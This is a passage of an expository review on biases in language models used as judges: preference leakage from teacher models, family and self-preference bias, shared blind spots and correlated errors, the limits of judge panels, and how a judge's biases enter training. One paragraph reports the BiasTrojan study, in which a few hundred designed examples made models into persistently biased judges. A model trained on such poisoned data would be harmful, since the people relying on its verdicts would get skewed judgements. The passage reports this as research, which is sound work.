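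The score does not show which judge is biased, since either GPT-4o or Gemini could be the fair one. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

The full results below include a later extension with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult questions.

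| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
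| Llama and Claude | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Four of the six pairs show leakage with both students and on both benchmarks. The other two, which both include Llama, show almost none. The exact size of the leakage depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7 to 38.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4 to 16.5 per cent on AlpacaEval. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was small under both wordings.

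### More distant relatives

The researchers then tested looser relations between the judge and the writer of the training text, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. To test descent, they trained new Mistral models on answers written by the Mistral students that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the new models, which had seen none of the judges' own text in this training. To test family relations, the researchers again had students learn from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but other models from the same two companies judged them.

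| Who wrote the training text | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, on the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, on new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A close relative (judges GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

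Judges' favour for related models remained almost as strong after an extra step of training. The first three averages differ by less than the change that new instructions produced, so they do not show whether the favour weakened at all. It was much weaker within a family and nearly vanished with the older judges. However, those judges were also less capable, and a judge that guesses more often will show less favour to any model.

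A student model usually learns from a mixture of sources. The researchers replaced part of the training text with answers written by people or by various other models, leaving 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent from the teacher. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. The score also tended to be higher for smaller students. Among Llama 3 models, it fell from 26.8 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23.4 per cent at 8 billion, though the Qwen 2.5 results were less regular.

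Leakage was much weaker when the teachers supplied only preference labels. The students first learned from text written by people and then, through DPO, from each teacher's labels. The average leakage score was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent when students copied the teacher's text, because a student learns more of its teacher's style from complete answers than from a series of choices. Showing four of the teacher's answers in the prompt to a model that had not been trained on the teacher's output produced no leakage.

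Public rankings provide a little evidence that judges favour related models. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 judge, while LMArena ranks models by people's votes. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on the output of OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and GPT-4 ranked one place higher. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

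### Whether judges recognise their students

Li and colleagues tested whether the three original judges recognised their own students' answers, since that could explain why a judge favours its students. They asked each judge whether an answer came from its own student and, separately, which of two answers did. No judge did appreciably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 41.0 to 53.2 per cent on single answers and from 29.8 to 52.0 per cent on pairs. Llama's 29.8 per cent on pairs is far enough below 50 to suggest that it could tell the answers apart but usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

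The students' answers did differ in recognisable ways. The researchers trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to identify which of the three students had written each answer, and it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A judge may therefore respond to a student's habits without being able to identify the student.

To find out which habits mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 per cent when the rewriting removed the style, 9.8 per cent when it removed the formatting and 11.2 per cent when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini students, the score fell from 18.8 per cent to 14.6, 14.5 and 18.2 per cent after the same changes. How the answers were written thus explains up to about half of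 the effect for the first pair and less than a quarter for the second. The rest may come from features that the rewriting missed, or from what the answers said.

Warning the judge against favouritism did not reduce its bias. In another test, Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled and that included answers from students of GPT-4. They measured bias as the rate at which the judge wrongly chose the favoured side minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. The bias was 17.8 percentage points with ordinary instructions and 18.3 with the warning. It fell to 7.3 when they adjusted the verdicts using the judge's known errors on similar comparisons.

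### Judges that inherit their preferences

GPT-4's verdicts were expensive, so researchers used them to train small open models that could judge more cheaply. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that these small judges come to prefer the answers of the model whose verdicts they were trained on, a tendency the paper calls teacher preference bias.

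Researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, and another on GPT-3.5's verdicts and explanations for the same answers. They then gave both copies a deliberately hard test. GPT-4 had written every worse answer, after it was told to go off topic or include errors, and other models had written the better ones.

| Judge | Better answer chosen on the hard test | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
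|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without this training | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Trained with the researchers' remedy | 39.1% | 71.5% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's output agreed with people slightly more often on ordinary comparisons than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, but it chose GPT-4's flawed answer more than four times out of five. A developer who checked only average agreement with people would have picked the more biased judge. The test cannot fully separate a preference for GPT-4's answers from a preference for polished writing, because no other strong model wrote flawed answers.

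The preference could have entered through the labels or the explanations. Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer. The model trained on GPT-4's output still did worse than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, by 5.0 points, so some of the bias must come from the explanations. The original gap was 8.7 points, which suggests that some comes from the labels too. On a second training set, however, the same restriction widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.3 points, so the evidence about labels is mixed.

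The remedy, AGDe-Judge, adds a second model that has no particular preference for GPT-4's answers. The researchers use it to discard doubtful labels, then to list serious flaws in both answers and rewrite GPT-4's explanation based on them. The resulting judge did better on the hard test than Mistral had before any of this training, but it still chose the wrong answer more than half the time.

Judges can inherit preferences that are unrelated to any particular model. *BiasTrojan*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes experiments on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Training on a few hundred biased examples was enough to make them biased judges, for instance by teaching them to trust appeals to authority or majority opinion. The bias spread to subjects outside the examples and survived extensive later training. The researchers designed the examples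 to teach the bias efficiently, using contrasting pairs and false chains of reasoning, so the same amount of ordinary training data may have a much weaker effect.

Reward models can also inherit preferences from the language model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

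Across 54 versions of such questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. These differences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten favourites on average.

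Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama and Gemma themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. For each word they compared the probability that the two models gave it as a reply:

relative preference = log P(word | Llama) − log P(word | Gemma)

The researchers also gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to produce, because the raw difference between the models can be huge for words that neither would ever produce. "Freedom" was at the Llama end, and "Love" was at the Gemma end, next to a formatting symbol. The gap between the two words generally grew with the size of the models.

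To test whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data, they needed about 100,000 preference pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both with that many pairs. Another group's reward models showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's training method is designed to preserve the starting model's abilities and may also preserve its values.

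This gives a second reason to expect family bias. A reward model built on Llama may favour values that a Llama chatbot already tends to express, even if people supplied every label. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and one-word replies are very different from the answers that reward models usually score.

### How strong family bias is

A direct test of family bias has to account for some families writing better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, with no model judging its own text. They measured the share of comparisons each judge awarded to each family.

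The gap between a judge's score for its own family and its average score for other families mostly reflected the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers in 62.0 per cent of their comparisons and other families' answers in an average of 46.0 per cent, a gap of 16 points. The other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4 per cent, so the Qwen judge gave its own family only 7.6 extra points. The Yi judge also gave its own family 7.6 extra points, scoring Yi at 49.7 per cent when the other judges gave it 42.1. The uncorrected gap did not show this bias because the Yi judge gave the other families 50.1 per cent.

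After this correction, all four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points. The preference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. However, the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of cases when the answers changed places. Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which removes position bias but also hides any family preference in those comparisons.

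They also measured how easily each judge could predict the answers. On average, judges assigned each word about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in their own family as when it came from another family. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. Predictability may therefore explain much of family bias, as it may explain some self-preference. But the analysis shows only that predictability and family bias are correlated, and the remaining family effect was too large to attribute to chance.

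Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to correct for quality. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people rated each one. The researchers fitted a model of this form:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + (judge's sensitivity × human score) + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

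The full version also allows for differences between the qualities rated, such as completeness and factual accuracy. If people rate two answers equally but a Claude judge regularly gives a higher score to the one from another Claude model, the difference appears as a family bonus.

GPT and Claude judges scored their relatives' answers higher than the human ratings would predict, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even scored its own answers lower than predicted. These family bonuses were small, but most answers scored between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could change the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results held when the researchers allowed for answer length, and when they replaced the human ratings with scores from judges outside the family. The method assumes that people and judges share any other preferences, such as for a certain style. If they don't,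 part of the measured bonus may come from that difference.

Other tests also found small or uneven effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge scored its own family 2.78 points lower than the other judges did. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label personality traits in pairs of answers. On average, each labeller's results for its own family differed in the expected direction, but only on a minority of the 40 traits.

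The clearest sign that an older judge may favour its successors comes from models that read images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour two later LLaVA models, which had inherited much of its training procedure. Qwen-based models favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, a count of 9 or more would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the Qwen result alone is modest evidence.

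Being similar to the judge does not always help a model. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) compared judges that produce text in two different ways. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one word or part of a word at a time. Diffusion models start with a block of placeholders or noise and refine many positions at once. Three models of each kind answered 150 prompts and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared each judge's scores with the average of the other five.

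Two of the six judges marked down related models. DiffusionGemma lowered their scores by 0.46 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered them by 0.21, while the other four judges showed no clear effect. However, five of the six scored their own answers higher than the other judges' scores would predict, and for four of them the effect was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against family bias than it may seem, because the models of each kind came from different developers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, "its own kind" meant models from Nvidia and Google. The closest relatives in the study, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, counted as different kinds, although Google made the first by retraining the second. If DiffusionGemma favoured Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma would look harsher on other diffusion models. Gemma 4 should then have shown a similar penalty against its own kind, but it did not. Casu and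 colleagues do show that producing text in the same way is not enough to make a judge favour another model.

### Different companies, the same training data

Suppose two companies each train a model on the same public collection of answers by GPT-4o, and one company then uses its model to judge the other's. This fits Li and colleagues' definition of preference leakage, even though the models come from different developers and so are not a family. GPT-4o wrote training text for the model being judged, and the judge descends from GPT-4o because it trained on GPT-4o's output.

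Under a strict reading of this definition, a great many models would count as related, because chatbot text is now common on the web pages that developers use for training. The amount of training text two models share is a more useful measure. In Li and colleagues' mixing experiment, the judge's favouritism grew with the teacher's share of the data, which supports this approach.

None of these studies tested this exact case. In Li and colleagues' experiment on descent, the model that wrote the training text was descended from the judge, whereas here the judge is descended from the writer. Liu and colleagues' small judges did descend from GPT-4, but they had learned from its verdicts and explanations, and GPT-4 itself wrote the answers they wrongly preferred.

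The leakage score could also miss favouritism, because it measures how far two judges disagree about the same students. If shared data has given both judges the same preference, they will agree, and the score will be near zero however biased they are. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that neither favours its student, or that the two judges have similar preferences.

A better test would be to train each company's model twice, once on the shared answers and once on the same number of answers written by people. Both versions of one company's model would then judge the two versions of the other company's model. Suppose the judge trained on the shared answers prefers the model trained on them in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the other judge prefers that model in 60 per cent. The second judge's preference may simply be because the shared answers train a better model. The extra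 10 points come from what the first judge learned from the shared answers, and human labels could be used to check whether they reflect favour or better judgement.

A developer who does not know what a rival model was trained on cannot run that test, but may be able to measure how predictable the rival's answers are to the judge. This requires the judge's word probabilities, which open models provide. Unusually predictable answers would be a warning sign of favouritism, even if different companies made the two models. Ordinary predictability would not rule out favouritism, because Awuni and colleagues still found part of the family effect after accounting for predictability.

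## Mistakes that judge and judged model share

A judge can score a bad answer highly because it gives too much weight to features such as length or similarity to its own writing, or because it misses the mistake. A blind spot is a kind of error that a judge regularly misses, often because it would make the same error itself.

Suppose a model writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900 and 2100. One judge approves the program because the judge favors long comments in code. A developer can discover this bias by deleting the comments and seeing the verdict change, or by using another judge that doesn't share the bias. A different judge approves the program because it makes the same mistake about leap years. Deleting the comments doesn't change that verdict, and other judges that make the same mistake approve the program too. The developer can't tell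 the program from a correct one unless someone tests a year such as 1900. Frameworks like CALM, which measure how often an irrelevant change alters the verdict, cannot detect this kind of mistake.

### How agreement hides errors

When two models both accept the same false claim, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement. How often it happens depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly the errors go together:

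false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, the other accepts 5 per cent and their errors are independent, 0.5 per cent of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, this share rises to 2.5 per cent. It cannot exceed 5 per cent, the share that the better model accepts.

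Finding all the errors two models share requires ground truth, but a developer can find some without it. Gorbett and colleagues show each model two opposite statements separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. If both accept only the false one, neither contradicts itself, and the check misses the error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, so the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4. The check is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves.

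The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. In their written answers, two models both accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims on average. When the researchers instead used probes, small classifiers, to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, the figure fell to 9.1 per cent. It fell only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

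### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To measure similarity beyond that, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. Two models that are right only half the time would agree on 33.3 per cent by chance, so the same 80 per cent agreement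 would give a similarity of 0.70. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same options count as similar even if their final choices differ.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, marked with an answer key, Llama scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

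The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Much of that arises because accurate models both resemble a good judge and deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and all nine were statistically significant. This does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. The researchers acknowledge that testing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

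Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*: how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

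They also showed how this affects grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Both problems arise when a developer has an older model grade a stronger successor from the older model's own knowledge. The successor loses marks on questions that only it gets right, and still receives marks for mistakes that both models make.

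### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so the trend does not seem to arise because good models get mainly hard questions wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers and, in the Hugging Face data, shared designs. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, and having the same developer with 2.2 points more. On Hugging Face, the increase was 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 points for having the same developer.

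Both studies compare strong and weak models from roughly the same period, so they do not track models from one generation to the next. They also rely on multiple-choice questions, which often include wrong options meant to be tempting. Mistakes in the answer key may also make the models look more similar than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. If the official answers to some of those questions are wrong, the models may have agreed because they were right.

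Tests of newer models found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that confident errors recurred across models from different providers more often than chance would predict. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.7.

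Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). Chen also gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were given, but all the models failed the same 10 questions (12.7 per cent) when they were not. Tempting wrong options therefore cannot be the only reason that models fail together. Options also let models guess correctly, which makes it less likely that a whole group will fail.

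The mathematics figure probably overstates the models' shared blind spots. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) collected twelve attempts by a single open model, Qwen3 235B, at each of the 500 problems in the same test. All twelve attempts failed on only 1.4 per cent of the problems, or about seven. Chen's 67 models all failed 17 problems in a subset of that test, so Qwen3 235B must have solved at least ten of those at least once. Chen's grading program may also have rejected some correct answers because of their format. And models that all failed a problem may have made different mistakes.

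### What a panel of judges can fix

If one judge may be wrong, a natural remedy is to average several. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose n judges each have error variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

For five judges with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is s²(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6s², where s² is the variance of a single judge. The average of n independent judges would have a variance of s²/n, so these five are equivalent to 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand with this correlation would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

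Variance also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the judges add half a point to every long answer, the average score for long answers will be half a point too high, no matter how many judges there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority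 vote was right about 94 per cent of the time.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 per cent. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the better judges, or using a statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability, recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

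Choosing judges from different families helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger drop in correlation in one version of their test, from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another version, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether three language models repeated the twelve most confident errors that a cheaper type of judge made on each of several test sets. On every set but one, the three models together repeated at least 30 of a possible 36.

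A panel can still correct faults that belong to individual members. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the largest judge from each of five model families on IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges, and it reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The quality of the members mattered more than the variety of families. In a test on Colombian law, a panel of 15 models answered the questions themselves. Their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

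Panels can also cancel out differences in strictness. Running every judge on every answer is expensive, so Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, have the judges take turns. Each answer gets one judge, and each judge grades the same number of answers. A judge that is always half a point too generous then raises every model's average by the same amount. They tested the method with five models that answered and judged MT-Bench questions, allowing five verdicts per question:

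| Who judges | Correlation with the full panel's ranking | How often the top model differs from the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 0.716 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.969 | 27.2% |
| Judges in rotation | 0.980 | 20.0% |

The comparison is with the full panel's ranking, so it measures how few resources a developer needs to reproduce the panel's opinion. Zhu and colleagues point out that any bias the five judges share remains in that ranking.

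A panel of models may be more useful when its members solve the problem themselves. In one of Liu's experiments, Qwen3 235B wrote twelve answers to each of 674 olympiad mathematics problems. The answer Qwen scored highest was right 62.2 per cent of the time, and its most frequent answer was right 65.4 per cent of the time. When a panel of models from different developers worked on each problem without seeing Qwen's answers, the panel's most common answer was right 72.6 per cent of the time.

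Voting by a panel of models works because the models' wrong answers differ, so no single wrong answer gets many votes. All the panel's members gave the same wrong answer on 0 to 4 per cent of problems in the mathematics tests, 3 per cent in a graduate science test and 14.3 per cent in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Most MMLU-Pro questions have only nine possible wrong answers, far fewer than a mathematics problem allows. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match, so it cannot be used for essays or advice.

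### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Some methods go further and adjust each judge's scores to bring them closer to the other judges' scores. In *UDA* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had ten models answer questions and judge one another's answers. They turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A small neural network adjusted how much each comparison counted, based partly on how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. They trained the network without human labels to move every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

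The correction raised the average correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking from 0.65 to 0.81 on a separate set of 100 prompts with human labels. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers anywhere from 21 per cent below to 56 per cent above the other judges' ratings. Afterwards, the range was 15 per cent below to 4 per cent above. Most of the judges' large errors were evidently specific to individual judges, because the correction would not have removed errors common to all ten.

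The paper's simplified mathematical model replaces each judge's error with a mixture of that error and the average error. If three judges have errors of +3, +1 and −1 points, the average is +1, and moving each error halfway to the average gives +2, +1 and 0. The total size of the errors falls from 5 to 3, but the average is still +1. If the errors are +3, +3 and 0, the average is +2, and the same step gives +2.5, +2.5 and +1. The two biased judges improve slightly, and the accurate one gets worse.

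Moving judges towards their average, however far, cannot remove an error they all share, because the average contains it. The real network is more flexible than the simplified model, but its training target is still the judges' average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges have the same bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method may reinforce it. The process also removes disagreement that might have helped a developer notice the problem. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping rubric criteria on which judges disagree can reduce self-preference, but this also keeps the criteria on which every judge makes the same mistake.

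Comparing the panel's verdicts with an external set of reference verdicts could expose an error the judges share, unless the reference contains it too. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far the reference shares the judges' errors. Every real panel the researchers tried violated the method's assumptions, so the method is not yet usable.

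### The argument that models grading models is circular

Some critics object to the practice itself, however good the judges are. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that one model's approval cannot justify another model's claim. In their account, a claim is justified when valid rules of inference connect it to observations. They consider a system in which a model can call on tools, one of which is another language model acting as an expert or judge. Their argument has three premises:

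1. The system treats the model's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts any tool's output as an observation, whether the tool looked something up or generated text.
3. Statements generated by a language model can influence whether the system accepts a claim.

Suppose the first model generates a statement that a task is high-risk, the system passes it to the expert, and the expert's output agrees. Under the second premise, this agreement counts as an observation, and under the third, it can lead the system to accept the statement. But the expert generated its output without observing anything about the task, so one generated statement is supported only by another. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that such a system cannot avoid circular justification, even with a more capable expert.

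The paper limits its conclusion to systems that meet all three premises, which it says describe the common designs. A developer can avoid this conclusion by labelling each tool as an observer, such as a database query, computation or generator, and not counting a generator's output as an observation.

It is a mistake, as the argument holds, to record a judge's approval as though someone had checked the facts. The argument is weaker where it concludes that the judging is "circular" because both models are "the same kind of process". Two human witnesses are also the same kind of source, yet the second can support the first if they do not make the same mistakes. Under the paper's definition of justification, only new observations or externally validated rules can strengthen a claim, so a model's verdict never could, however accurate it was.

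A judge's verdict can be good evidence of whether an answer is correct, even though it is not a direct observation. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a judge approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it approves 45 correct and 15 wrong, so its approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50 to 75 per cent. If the judge shares the model's blind spots and approves 90 per cent of the wrong answers too, the chance stays at 50 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the judge's error rates, which people can measure and which may well be lower for a more capable judge.

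### Whether checking is easier than producing

A judge that is no better at a task than the model it grades can still be useful if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the same holds for creative work, because a writer has to search a vast range of possible texts while a critic only has to assess one. But there is no exact test for a good story, so choosing the texts a judge prefers raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any is good.

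In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) directly measured the gap between models' ability to check facts and their ability to supply them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could supply the answers. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on real share prices and basketball scores, mainly for older events, which probably appear less often in training data.

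When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct when checking. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A judge with this weakness would approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

In practice, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to MT-Bench problems that it could solve itself. When Qwen3 235B chose among its own answers to olympiad problems, it did worse by scoring them than by taking the most frequent one. Checking may lose its advantage when a judge has to find a flaw in a long, plausible solution, particularly one that it wrote.

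Where checking is easier, the judge makes fewer errors, which reduces false agreement even if the remaining errors are more alike. Suppose two judges each accept 20 per cent of wrong answers, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both then accept the same wrong answer 8.8 per cent of the time, according to Gorbett and colleagues' formula. If better judges each accept only 10 per cent but their correlation rises to 0.5, that figure falls to 5.5 per cent. Fewer wrong answers get past both judges, but the second judge now accepts 55 per cent of the wrong answers that the first accepts, up from 44 per cent.

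## How a judge's preference enters the model it trains

A judge steers a model's training only by scoring some of the model's answers above others. If a judge added half a point to everything a model wrote, the model's benchmark results would be too high, but its training would not change. A bias can therefore pass into a model only if it favours some of the model's answers over others and the model can produce more of what the judge favours.

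### One round of training

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. A training run repeats this for hundreds of steps with new prompts. If the same judge grades throughout, the run can count as a single round.

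Subtracting the average removes anything the judge adds to every answer in the group. If a judge gave the same bonus to everything a related model wrote, the bonus would not affect that model's training, since the model wrote all eight answers. But the eight will differ in how closely they resemble the judge's own writing. If the judge prefers text it can easily predict, the answers most like its own writing will score highest, and training will move the model towards the judge's style.

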